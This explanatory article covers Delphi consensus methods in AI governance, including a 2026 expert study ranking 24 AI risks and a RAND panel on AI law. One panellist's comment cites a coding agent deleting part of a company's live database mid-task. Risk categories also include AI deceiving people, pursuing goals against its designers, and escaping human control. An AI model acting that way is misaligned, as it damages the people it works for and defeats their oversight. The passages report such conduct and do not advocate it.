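# Delphi and other multi-round consensus methods among AI safety and governance experts

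## What a Delphi study is and how it reached AI governance

In a Delphi study, organisers question a panel of experts over several rounds. The experts answer separately and anonymously. Between rounds, the organisers, called the monitor team in older literature, send everyone a summary of the group's answers so that each expert can reconsider and revise. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a Californian institute that advised the US Air Force, developed the method in the early 1950s, and planners in industry, education and public health later adopted it. Researchers have also applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), at first mainly to study AI's uses in fields such as health care and manufacturing or the ethical issues it raises, and more recently to rank its risks, rate laws and policies, and quantify the harm it might do.

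### One question through three rounds

In a hypothetical Delphi study, nine computer security specialists estimate by questionnaire the probability that attackers using AI will cause more than $100 billion of damage in a single cyberattack within five years. Their answers, in ascending order, are 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 10, 20, 30 and 60 percent. The monitor team sends all nine the median (the middle answer), which is 8 percent, and the interquartile range (the range of the middle half of the answers), which is 3 to 20 percent.

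In the second round everyone answers again, and anyone whose answer is still outside that band has to explain why in writing. The answers are now 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 10, 15, 20 and 60, so two people must explain theirs. The panellist who answered 2 writes that no attack so far has come near such a sum. The panellist who answered 60 writes that thousands of firms depend on the same few cloud providers, and that one successful attack could stop all of them at once. Delphi researchers call such a written reason a rationale. The team passes on both rationales without names, together with the new median (still 8) and the new band (4 to 15). Everything panellists see between rounds, both figures and reasons, is called the feedback.

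In the third round, the nine experts answer 3, 5, 5, 8, 10, 10, 12, 15 and 50. The median has risen to 10 and the band has narrowed to between 5 and 12. The argument about cloud providers seems to have raised the low answers a little, while the expert who made it has come down only to 50. The final report gives the median, the band and the rationales. It should also give the 50, because that expert has read the others' reasons and still thinks the odds are even.

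Real exercises follow much the same course, sometimes with more rounds. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a routine with four questionnaires, in which panellists whose answers fall outside the interquartile range must defend or re-evaluate them. In the extra round, the team also collects counter-arguments to the outliers' reasons and circulates them to the panel.

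### What the features are for

Four features distinguish a standard Delphi study: anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback and a statistical summary of the group's answers. The reasons for them are mostly objections to committees, which Norman Dalkey, one of the method's two originators at RAND, set out in *Delphi* (1967). When advisers disagree, a decision-maker will usually have them meet, and Dalkey thought such meetings did several kinds of harm.

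One problem with group discussion was that a single member could dominate it. Psychologists had found that a group's opinion tends to follow whoever talks most, and that talking most has no significant connection with knowing most. Delphi addresses this by having participants answer in writing and without names, so nobody can dominate the discussion and nobody knows which estimate is the senior person's.

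Another problem with group discussion was noise, Dalkey's term for irrelevant or redundant material that buries the useful part. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, added that much of what people say in meetings serves their own interests or the group's, even when it sounds like work on the problem. Controlled feedback deals with this by letting only selected material through, which gives a good deal of power to whoever selects it. In a standard reference also titled *The Delphi Method*, Linstone and Turoff (1975) wrote that common reasons for failure include a monitor team that imposes its own view of the problem on the panel and summaries that panellists read in different ways.

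The remaining problem was pressure to compromise, since a committee has to come out with a view. Dalkey pointed to the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, in which group pressure distorted what individuals reported as their own judgment. Participants in a Delphi don't have to agree, because the group's answer is a statistic computed from their individual answers. Dalkey regarded some spread of opinion in the last round as normal. The later habit of treating a Delphi as a way to produce consensus fits poorly with that view.

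The usual statistic for a numerical question is the median, and a simple argument supports it without any data. Suppose the true answer lies above the median. Then everyone who answered below the median, about half the panel, is further from the truth than the median is. The same holds in reverse if the truth lies below. So the median always does at least as well as half the experts, and as more than half if, as usually happens, the panel's answers lie on both sides of the truth. Dalkey called this a very weak statement. It means that the median beats picking one expert at random, but not that either is close to the truth. Dalkey also noted that a group holds at least as much misinformation as any one of its members.

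Unlike the other features of a Delphi study, repeated rounds do not correct a specific problem with committees. Dalkey counted rounds and feedback as one feature, since feedback is of no use to people who cannot answer again. The two are still worth separating, because people may revise an answer just from thinking about the question a second time. In one early RAND experiment, the answers of a control group that received no feedback converged about as much as those of the group that did. A second round can also show two experts who seem to disagree about a risk that they only read its definition differently.

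Few studies keep all four features unchanged. Researchers call a study a modified Delphi when it changes one of them, for instance by adding a live discussion. Linstone and Turoff declined to define the method tightly and described it broadly as a way of structuring communication so that a group as a whole can deal with a complex problem. By their time, some teams had already replaced the monitor with a computer, which compiled the results as they came in and eliminated separate rounds.

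### From bombing estimates to policy questions

The first Delphi was a secret study for the Air Force, which Dalkey and Helmer (1963) later described publicly in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*. The seven panellists were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. They had to choose the best industrial targets in the United States from the viewpoint of a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount. *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?* (Mukherjee, 2017) gives the bomb size as 20 kilotons and the target as a reduction to a quarter of previous output. Olaf Helmer, a mathematician who had emigrated from Germany, is the Helmer-Hirschberg of the 1967 paper.

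Their first estimates ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000, with a median of 200. After five rounds, about a week apart, they ranged from 167 to 360, with a median of 276. The highest estimate was now a little more than twice the lowest, down from a hundred times. Because the median rose by more than a third, the panel did not simply converge on its initial median. Something in the exchange, whether the data, the reasons or second thoughts, pushed the estimates upward. Nobody could check whether 276 was a good answer. Mukherjee remarks that the experts had a week between rounds to talk to each other, and could in any case have agreed on a number that was quite wrong.

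According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, RAND produced the report in November 1951 and it stayed secret for ten years. Dalkey's own history gives 1953 as the year the two researchers introduced repeated rounds with feedback. The name came from the Air Force project, and Dalkey thought it misleading because a questionnaire has little in common with an oracle.

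A long-range forecast that Helmer and Theodore Gordon published at RAND in 1964 made the method known outside defence circles. Its panellists first proposed developments that might occur in six fields, including automation, space and the prevention of war, and then estimated the year by which each had an even chance of happening. Industry adopted the technique at once. Linstone and Turoff put the number of Delphi studies in the hundreds by 1969 and perhaps the thousands by 1974. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), a review published by RAND, concluded that the conventional method was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

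Participants in both the bomb study and the 1964 forecast estimated quantities and dates, which have true answers even if nobody knows them yet. Many policy questions have no true answer. Whether a government should license AI developers, for example, depends partly on what one wants from government, and averaging the views of people who want different things may produce a figure that matches nobody's view. Murray Turoff proposed the Policy Delphi in 1970 for such cases. It keeps the questionnaires and the rounds, but the organisers seek the full range of positions, with the arguments and assumptions behind each, instead of agreement.

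This change of aim alters the design. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) explain in *Governing rapid technological change* that Turoff wanted a deliberately mixed panel, since leaving out a camp defeats the purpose. In their own Policy Delphi on European AI rules, they went further and let new experts join in the second round. That would spoil an attempt to measure how opinions change, but it does no harm when the aim is to map the opinions that exist.

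### Agreement, convergence and stability

Reports of Delphi studies often confuse agreement, convergence and stability. Agreement means enough of the panel gives the same or nearly the same answer. Convergence means the spread of answers narrows from one round to the next. Stability means answers have largely stopped changing.

In a hypothetical Delphi study, ten panellists rate the statement "Governments should require a licence to train the largest AI models" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the second round, five choose 1 and five choose 5. They read each other's reasons, and in the third round all ten repeat their ratings. The answers are stable but have not converged, and the panel is as far from agreement as the scale allows. The average is 3, "neither agree nor disagree", a view none of them holds. A fourth round would probably be pointless, and an honest report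 would describe the two camps and their reasons. Something like this happened in a few of the early exercises, where the answers clustered around two values.

If the two camps soften, one to 2 and the other to 4, the gap between them halves. That is strong convergence, but they are still on opposite sides of the question. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) found that in RAND's own experiments, a wide spread in the first round usually shrank with every round that followed. A narrowing spread is therefore roughly what the procedure should produce on any topic, and is weak evidence that the panel has settled a question.

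A study that claims agreement needs a consensus criterion, a numerical rule for when the panel counts as agreeing. The choice of rule can decide the result. In the cyberattack example, seven of the nine final answers (78 percent) lie within five points of the median, so the panel has reached consensus under a 75 percent criterion but not under an 80 percent one. Organisers should set the rule in the study plan, before the first questionnaire goes out, because choosing it after seeing the answers in effect means choosing the finding.

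Ojanen and colleagues graded consensus using cut-offs from an earlier study. They added up the percentage of panellists who chose neighbouring points at one end of a five-point scale, such as 1 or 2, and called consensus high above 80 percent, medium above 70 and low above 60. An item can therefore be labelled "low consensus" even when more than a third of the panel did not choose that end of the scale. Such percentages also depend on who is still answering by the last round. Linstone and Turoff warned that if organisers ignore disagreement, discouraged dissenters drop out and leave an artificial consensus.

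### Why AI governance took it up

AI governance closely matches the circumstances in which Linstone and Turoff recommend a Delphi. The problem is hard to analyze precisely but can benefit from pooled judgment. The experts come from different fields and aren't used to talking to each other. Some of their disagreements are so sharp or politically awkward that the discussion needs a referee or anonymity. For example, an employee of an AI company may be willing to anonymously give a rating that the employer would never publish.

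AI governance researchers use Delphi studies mainly because data are scarce. Insurers can price house fires from past cases, but the AI harms that worry governments most are rare or have not happened yet, so their frequency is unknown. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) chose the method for this reason, and because the field changes so quickly, when they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Rapid change also makes lawmaking difficult. Ojanen and colleagues cite David Collingridge's idea that a technology's risks are hard to foresee until it is in wide use, and by then it is hard to regulate. A panel can at least give a view before the evidence is in, but the process still takes time. Saeri and colleagues questioned their experts in late 2025 and published in June 2026.

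Delphi methods also appeal in AI governance because many of its disputes are about values, and the Policy Delphi is better suited to these. Examples include how much weight present discrimination deserves relative to a possible catastrophe, and how much economic growth a country should give up for caution. Even so, the method was slow to reach AI governance. Ojanen and colleagues looked at earlier Delphi studies of AI and found mostly work on particular sectors, such as health care, education and manufacturing, and very little on how to govern the technology.

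A Delphi is attractive when data are lacking, but that lack also leaves no way to check its results. Dalkey reported in 1967 that on questions with known answers, RAND's panels tended to converge and their medians moved towards the truth more often than not. On questions that nobody could check, he would say only that opinions converged. Most questions about AI risk cannot be checked either, at least for now.

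In April and May 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts to rate 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks) should do. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports that 51 experts replied and that, on average across the statements, 85.2 percent of them somewhat or strongly agreed. The survey had only one round, so the experts could not see the group's ratings and reconsider. The results therefore record their initial views and don't show whether the few objectors had reasons that would have persuaded the rest.

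## The 272-expert study ranking AI risks

Unlike the 2023 survey, the study by Saeri and colleagues let experts revise their answers after seeing the group's ratings and reasons. Its 272 experts first answered in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and again in November. The study aimed to rank 24 kinds of AI risk and to find out who is exposed to each and who should deal with it. The 24 kinds come from the AI Risk Repository, a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) whose compilers sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. They range from toxic content and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with those of their designers.

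### What the experts had to answer

The main question was about severity. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. For example, an expert could put 60 points on substantial, 25 on severe and 15 on catastrophic. Choosing only "substantial" would have left out the 40% chance this expert gave to worse harm.

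Each panellist did this once for each of two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address them. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short because they feared that a more specific one, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor people on a number that few could interpret. They accept that panellists may therefore have had quite different policies in mind. One panellist objected to the word "cost-effective", arguing that nobody cuts costs on safety in nuclear power.

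Experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 sectors of the economy are to each risk, and how responsible each actor is for addressing it. The actors included developers of general-purpose AI, companies that deploy AI, governance bodies, users, and "affected stakeholders", meaning people who don't use the AI but are affected by its decisions.

For all these questions, experts rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, so 163 people rated the lack of transparency in AI systems and 34 rated environmental harm. The restriction makes sense because a privacy lawyer may know little about bioweapons, but it means that 24 overlapping groups of different sizes produced the ranking. Saeri and colleagues note that people may be especially worried about the risks they work on. The whole panel considered all 24 risks in only one question, which asked them to pick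 up to three that concerned them most.

### Feedback and anonymity

Between rounds, panellists saw a histogram of the ratings for each question. They also saw the written comments, without names, below a summary written by a language model. The survey filled in their earlier answers, so they could leave any rating they didn't want to change.

The supplement reproduces the feedback on one risk, AI pursuing its own goals. It summarises 12 comments, starting with the expectation of substantial to severe harm, then widespread doubt that pragmatic mitigations would be enough, and finally the view that current systems have no goals of their own. Since 125 people had claimed expertise in this risk, the reasons shared with panellists came from a small minority of them. At least some panellists read the summary closely. One quoted its line about AI lacking goals and argued against it with the example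 of a coding agent that deletes part of a company's live database while carrying out a task.

Linstone and Turoff's warning about monitor teams whose summaries mislead the panel therefore also applies to software here. Saeri and colleagues say they reviewed all the content that language models helped produce, but they report no test of whether a differently worded summary would have changed the ratings.

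Panellists were anonymous to one another throughout the study. The paper has 188 authors, of whom five formed the core team that designed and analysed the study, and many of the rest had sat on the panel. The acknowledgements name further panellists, and others chose to stay anonymous. The paper does not attach names to ratings or comments. MIT Sloan's press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), presents this as a way of limiting the influence of individual interests. It also prevents readers from checking whether, for instance, employees of AI companies assigned those companies less responsibility than everyone else did.

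### Which risks came out on top

The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity. The intervals are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
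| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. "Dangerous capabilities" covers what AI systems can do, such as deceiving people or designing weapons, whether the harm comes from misuse, accident or the system's own conduct. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to attack. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon fits both of the last two categories.

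The first and fifth risks differ by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the intervals overlap, so the order within this group means little. The intervals show only how much the average would vary with a different sample of similar experts, so they can't be used to judge whether such experts are right.

Under business as usual, the experts' average probability of catastrophe was above 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks remained above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities (12 percent), weapons and cyberattacks (12 percent), environmental harm (12 percent), inequality and unemployment (11 percent), and power centralisation (11 percent). All 24 stayed at 5 percent or more. Saeri and colleagues use 10 percent as a reference level for comparing risks, and warn that small changes in the wording of the scale could move individual risks above or below it.

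These figures are means, whereas Delphi studies traditionally report medians, and with probabilities the choice can make a large difference. If eight experts put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent and two put it at 80 percent, the mean is 20 percent and the median is 5. Answers in the published comments varied widely. One expert gave governance failure a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. Another, writing about discrimination by AI, put 70 points on substantial harm, 30 on severe and none on catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues write that experts diverged sharply over how much probability to put on catastrophe, and they did not apply a consensus criterion to the severity ratings. The finding about the 18 risks is therefore an average of opinions and doesn't show that the panel agreed.

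The mean severity score is also limited because it treats every step on the scale as equally large. A risk certain to cause substantial harm scores 3, as does a risk with an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm. The first would kill at most 99 people, while the second might kill more than a million, so the probability of catastrophe is a better basis for ranking for anyone who cares mainly about the worst outcomes. On that measure, competitive dynamics drops from the leading group to fourth of the five.

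Mitigations lowered the average severity of every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe fell most for risks that started high, such as competitive dynamics, which went from about 17 percent to 7 percent. The experts may think such risks are easier to reduce, but a risk that starts high also has further to fall, and Saeri and colleagues say their design cannot separate the two explanations. Each expert also answered for both scenarios, and few people would say that cost-effective precautions do nothing. A panellist who had moved the figures by about five points wondered how much of the change came from a preference for round numbers.

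The question put to the whole panel produced a much weaker pattern. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by only 26.8 percent of the experts. Power centralisation followed with 23.5 percent, disinformation and influence with 22.1, and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality with 21.6 each. Picking three of the 24 risks at random would have given each risk 12.5 percent, so the top risk received about twice the share expected by chance. Two of the five most severe risks, competitive dynamics and false information, are missing from the top five concerns. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern and twentieth on severity. Some difference was to be expected, because the experts were now judging risks outside their own field and perhaps counting harms that the severity scale does not capture well, but it means that which risks appear to worry experts most depends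 heavily on how the question is asked.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm, and an outcome is catastrophic if it reaches the top threshold for any of them, such as more than a million deaths, financial losses of $100 billion or more, global democratic collapse, a global loss of privacy, or a breakdown of trust so complete that people cannot tell what is true. A 21 percent chance of catastrophe is the chance of reaching that level for at least one kind of harm, and the published averages don't show which kind the experts had in mind.

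The scale puts deaths and dollars in the same row, which implies an exchange rate between them, though nobody has a good one. Taken literally, the top of the "substantial" level equates 99 casualties with $100 million, or about $1 million each. The top of "severe" equates a million deaths with $10 billion, or $10,000 each, and the bottom of "catastrophic" equates a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 each. Harms can therefore reach the top level much more easily through financial losses than through deaths. Saeri and colleagues concede that the levels may not match across kinds of harm. For example, an authoritarian regime nobody can remove might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They think fixing this would take a separate Delphi study on the scale alone.

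The financial column also has a gap between severe losses, which run from $100 million to $10 billion, and catastrophic losses, which start at $100 billion. In the first draft, catastrophic losses started at $10 billion, but six experts who tested the questionnaire found that too low, since some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. The team raised the threshold but didn't add a sixth level to fill the gap, because that would have made the task more tiring. A $50 billion loss, which is plausible for cybercrime, therefore fits no level, and one panellist asked which level to choose for losses in this range.

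The most damaging ambiguity is probably whether the $100 billion means one disaster or the total over five years. Comments on four of the risks (discrimination, false information, cyberattacks and fraud) refer to a threshold of $20 billion a year, apparently $100 billion divided by five. The excerpts carry no identifiers, so one person may have written all four. The commenter argued that, on this reading, scams and cyberattacks that use AI are already catastrophic, so the probability should be close to 100 percent. An expert who pictures a single $100 billion disaster would give a far lower figure, but the study averaged both kinds of answers together.

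Another panellist pointed out that, on the cumulative reading, if a million software engineers who earn $100,000 each spend a year out of work, the $100 billion loss counts as a catastrophe on the scale, even if AI has made society as a whole much richer. A commenter on unequal performance asked whether harm should be measured in absolute terms or against a world without AI. The commenter's example was a formula for estimating kidney function that works less well for some groups of patients, some of whom may miss out on a transplant. The formula does harm, but it may do less harm than having no estimate if the alternative is a blood test that those patients' insurance won't cover.

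The same question came up on the one forum thread where outsiders discussed the study. Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* announced the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, where commenter Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of AI alone. Grilo suggested that if they would not change much, AI may not have raised the risks at all, and may only have become associated with them because people are building it into everything.

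This seems a fair objection to several categories. The cyberattack risk, for example, covers attacks that use AI even if the attackers would have managed without it. Comparing the two scenarios partly answers the objection by showing how much harm the panel thinks extra precautions could prevent, but neither scenario describes a world without AI. The thread shows no reply from Slattery. A later copy of *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* lists no comments on the version posted to LessWrong, another forum where people often discuss AI risk. Nearly all the detailed criticism of the scale therefore comes from the panellists.

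AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems might be harmed, fitted the scale worst. None of the ten columns covers harm to an AI, so the instructions told experts to adapt the column for human rights. Some panellists rated the chance that AI systems can suffer, while others rated the chance that people will make bad decisions because they wrongly believe AI systems can suffer. Saeri and colleagues count AI welfare among the 24 risks but left it out of their main charts, and they caution against reading its low ratings as a judgment that it is unimportant.

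### No figure for AI as a whole

The study did not ask for the chance that at least one of the 18 risks rated at 10 percent or higher would end in catastrophe, and that chance cannot be calculated from the experts' answers. If the risks were independent and each stood at exactly 10 percent, it would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent. If they overlapped so completely that one disaster would count under all of them, it would be no more than the largest single figure, 21.5 percent. The panel's actual belief lies somewhere in that range, or possibly above it. MIT Sloan reports the researchers' warning that the risks overlap and should not be added up.

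The overlap also affects the ranking, because panellists handled it in opposite ways. The expert who gave governance failure 40 percent reasoned that it directly causes other harms, such as racing and unsafe deployment. An expert scoring lack of transparency rated it low, arguing that all its bad effects belong to other risks on the list. Both positions are reasonable, but the rank of a risk that mostly works through others depends on which position its raters took.

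Public accounts have made the study's figures less clear. In *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), a news release from The University of Queensland, where several of the researchers are based, core team member Michael Noetel describes "at least a 10 per cent chance" of a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The "or" makes this defensible, but a quick reader may take away a 10 percent chance of a million deaths, which the study did not measure. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) is less accurate. Its headline states that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities, but the figure of about one in five is the average probability the experts gave to catastrophe from such capabilities, not the share of experts who hold that view.

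### Who is exposed and who is responsible

The other main finding is a mismatch between those AI might harm and those who should prevent the harm. AI users and affected stakeholders received median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, but affected stakeholders usually received only 2 or 3 for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies received 4 or 5 for responsibility, and the developers received 3 or 4 for vulnerability. Companies that supply computing power and data received the lowest vulnerability ratings, at 2 for most risks, and comparatively low responsibility ratings.

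The panel considered information (which includes publishing, broadcasting and telecommunications), national security and finance the most exposed sectors. Health care scored 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance. Hotels and restaurants, agriculture and manufacturing, and the arts mostly scored 2 or 3. One panellist thought the score for hotels and restaurants was too low because the category also included civic and religious organisations, and cited a 2022 cyberattack on the Red Cross that exposed the data of more than 515,000 vulnerable people.

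Part of the mismatch follows from defining affected stakeholders as the people AI affects, which makes it unsurprising that they are vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues point out that the same pattern exists in aviation and medicine, where passengers and patients bear the risk and engineers and manufacturers are responsible for safety. In their view, AI differs because it lacks the standards, enforcement and liability that address the mismatch in other fields.

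Responsibility was harder to rate because its definition combined three questions: who ought to lead, who has the skills and resources, and whose actions contribute to the harm. An actor can score high on one and low on another. One panellist rated governance bodies "minimally responsible" for fraud and compared them to judges, who hold criminals to account but are not responsible for crimes. Another thought users should be held more responsible than AI's makers for its discriminatory uses, since a knife manufacturer held liable for stabbings would end up selling blunt knives. A third argued that chatbot makers owe nothing to displaced call centre workers, because the workers' employers decided to replace them.

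Saeri and colleagues describe disagreement about vulnerability as largely factual and disagreement about responsibility as largely a matter of values, which more evidence would not settle. By that account, the responsibility ratings are closer to what a Policy Delphi collects, and the arguments behind them matter at least as much as the medians.

On MIT's results page for the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the research team writes that experts point to rules backed by enforcement, stronger controls and international coordination. Some panellists called for regulation in their comments. But the questionnaire did not include questions about which measures would work or which ones governments should adopt, a limitation Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. These recommendations are therefore mainly the researchers' own inference from the ratings.

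### When the panel counted as agreeing

The study set a consensus criterion for vulnerability and responsibility ratings. At least 90 percent of ratings had to be within one point of the median, and a minimum share had to equal the median. The methods section gives this share as more than 60 percent, but the supplement gives it as more than 50 percent. The chart captions mention only the 90 percent condition.

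Whichever version the team applied, it works differently at the ends of a five-point scale than in the middle. If the median is 5, more than half of the panel must have chosen 5, because no higher rating exists to balance the lower ones. Every item with a median of 5 therefore meets the supplement's 50 percent condition. An item with a median of 3 can fail it, since a panel split evenly across the five ratings has a median of 3 even though only 20 percent chose 3.

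The 90 percent condition is also easier to meet at the ends of the scale. Answers can be too far above or below a median of 3, but only too far below a median of 5. In a hypothetical panel rating one item, 50 percent choose 3, 20 percent each choose 2 and 4, and 5 percent each choose 1 and 5. Exactly 90 percent are within one point of the median, but only 50 percent are on it, so the item fails under both versions of the full rule. If everyone's opinion moved up by two points, they would differ as much as before, but those who would have chosen 6 or 7 would have to choose 5, the top of the scale. The result would be 75 percent on 5, 20 percent on 4 and 5 percent on 3, which is a consensus under every version.

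Each cell in the study pairs one actor with one risk. The panel reached consensus on 81 percent of the cells with a median rating of 5, but on only 14 percent of those rated "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable and disagree more about the moderate cases. Some of this difference is probably real, since it is easier to be sure that users are exposed to scams than to say how exposed a cloud provider is to misinformation. But some of the gap would appear even if the panel disagreed to the same degree about everything. Separating the two effects would require the full distribution of ratings in each cell, especially the moderate ones, because a median of 3 can come from a panel that is unsure or from two camps at 1 and 5.

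### Whether anyone changed their mind

A three-round Delphi study can show how opinions change, and Saeri and colleagues write in their introduction that the method helps distinguish stable consensus from premature convergence. But neither the paper nor its supplement reports how opinions changed. They don't compare the spread of opinion in September with that in November, count revised ratings or measure stability. Readers therefore can't tell from them whether the panel reached its views through the exchange or held them from the start.

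The published comments show that some experts changed their ratings. One raised the vulnerability of education to risks from interacting AI agents from "minimally" to "highly" after reading the others' reasons. Another raised the severity scores for competitive dynamics after deciding that several disasters could start with developers cutting corners. Others kept their ratings, including one who acknowledged being outside the consensus on false information. The researchers chose these excerpts because the comments were clear, concrete and representative of the arguments, so the excerpts can't show how common either response was.

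The pre-filled answers would complicate any count of changed ratings. Leaving a rating alone took no effort, so an unchanged answer might reflect a considered view or a panellist hurrying through a long questionnaire. A changed answer is better evidence of a considered view, because the panellist had to alter it. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, and if the files keep the three rounds separate, anyone could count the changes and see whether ratings moved towards or away from the group's median.

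## Panels that rated laws and policies

Saeri and colleagues asked how severe AI risks are and who should deal with them, but not which laws or policies would help. Two smaller Delphi studies, one in the United States and one in Europe, did ask experts about laws and policies. The American panel considered voluntary safety standards one of the two most promising options, while 80 percent of the European panel rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation. This apparent disagreement arises partly because the American researchers were looking for measures that could work in practice, whereas the European panel was asked what the European Union (EU) should do.

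### What the American panel preferred

For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, RAND researchers Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) questioned 24 US experts in AI technology and policy. In three online rounds in January and February 2025, the panellists evaluated 11 categories of legal and policy measures that might give people incentives to make an AI catastrophe less likely. The catastrophes included cyberattacks, the misuse of AI to make bioweapons, and loss of human control over AI systems.

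The panel rated most categories of measures as uncertain in both desirability and feasibility. The two most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. The least promising were mandatory audits, government-imposed restrictions on particular actors, and mandatory safety standards.

Safety standards therefore appear near both ends of the ranking, depending on whether companies have to follow them. The panel seems to have objected more to compulsion than to the standards themselves. The "least promising" rating doesn't show whether panelists thought no government would manage to impose mandatory standards, or thought such standards would do harm, for instance by fixing today's testing methods in law when better ones may exist next year.

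Romanosky and colleagues suggest strengthening incentives to find and disclose risks through structured disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours for researchers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) explains why researchers might need this protection. To show that a model will help with something dangerous, an outsider usually has to make it do so, and AI companies implicitly threaten to ban people who demonstrate such flaws. A safe harbour would protect those who act in good faith. Congress already encourages companies to protect and reward people who look for ordinary software vulnerabilities, but in 2024 AI safety researchers had no equivalent.

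Measures like these need no new federal regulator, which probably helped their ratings. But a reported flaw reduces the risk only if the developer fixes it, and a safe harbour doesn't require the developer to do so.

ThinkTankWeekly's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), a short summary on a site that condenses think-tank reports, gives average effectiveness ratings of 3.3 for AI developers, 3.0 for users without bad intentions and 2.3 for malicious users. The order is plausible, since a company has more to lose from breaking a rule than someone who is already planning an attack. But the scores are weak evidence, because the summary gives the panel size as 16 instead of 24 and reports that the experts found nearly every category desirable, whereas RAND's own account describes the desirability of most as uncertain. This conflict also matters for policy,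 because a change of politics would remove the obstacle if the experts wanted these measures and thought politics would block them, but not if they doubted that the measures were worth having.

### Why the panel grew more sceptical

By the end of the study, panellists had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories. Experts in a Delphi read one another's reasons, so the pessimists may have persuaded the others, but the change of US government during the study could also explain the shift. Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and, according to China's English-language state broadcaster CGTN (2026), scrapped Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI oversight on his first day. That order had required AI companies to share safety test results with the government. An expert who thought mandatory audits fairly feasible in early January could have lowered that rating by February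 because of the news alone.

The ratings could also have fallen because panellists simply reconsidered their answers, as the control group in RAND's early experiment suggests, or because the more optimistic panellists stopped answering.

A control group would help separate the effect of feedback from that of events. In a hypothetical version of the study, the researchers divide the panel at random and send the usual feedback to only one half. Both halves then rate the measures again on the same dates. On a five-point scale, the average feasibility rating falls from 3.4 to 2.7 in the half with feedback and from 3.4 to 3.0 in the half without it. Both halves followed the same news and had the same time to think, so news and second thoughts account for a fall of about 0.4, and feedback for the other 0.3. With 24 experts, however, each half would contain only 12 people, and one person changing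 a rating by three points would move the average by 0.25.

Comparing the categories would take less work. If the change of government caused the decline, measures that depend on the federal government should have declined more than measures that companies or states can adopt on their own. But feedback could produce the same pattern if panellists' written reasons were about the new administration. The two causes would then be hard to separate even in principle, because some panellists would have learned from the feedback what others had learned from the news.

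The final ratings are still a reasonable record of what these experts thought in February 2025, but the decline doesn't support the conclusion that careful deliberation makes experts doubt regulation. Those ratings may partly reflect a discouraging month for people who favoured federal rules.

### What happened after the last round

The panel thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures against catastrophic AI risks within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues concluded that progress might depend on states, companies and non-governmental bodies, and that decision-makers might do well to focus on promising measures that need no federal involvement.

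Federal policy has mostly gone the way the panel expected. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine the most advanced AI systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, but Newsday (2026) reported that participation is voluntary for developers. The White House has also proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulatory bodies, according to the machine-written summary in AGORA, a database of AI policies (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026). The proposal had not become law when AGORA collected the text in July.

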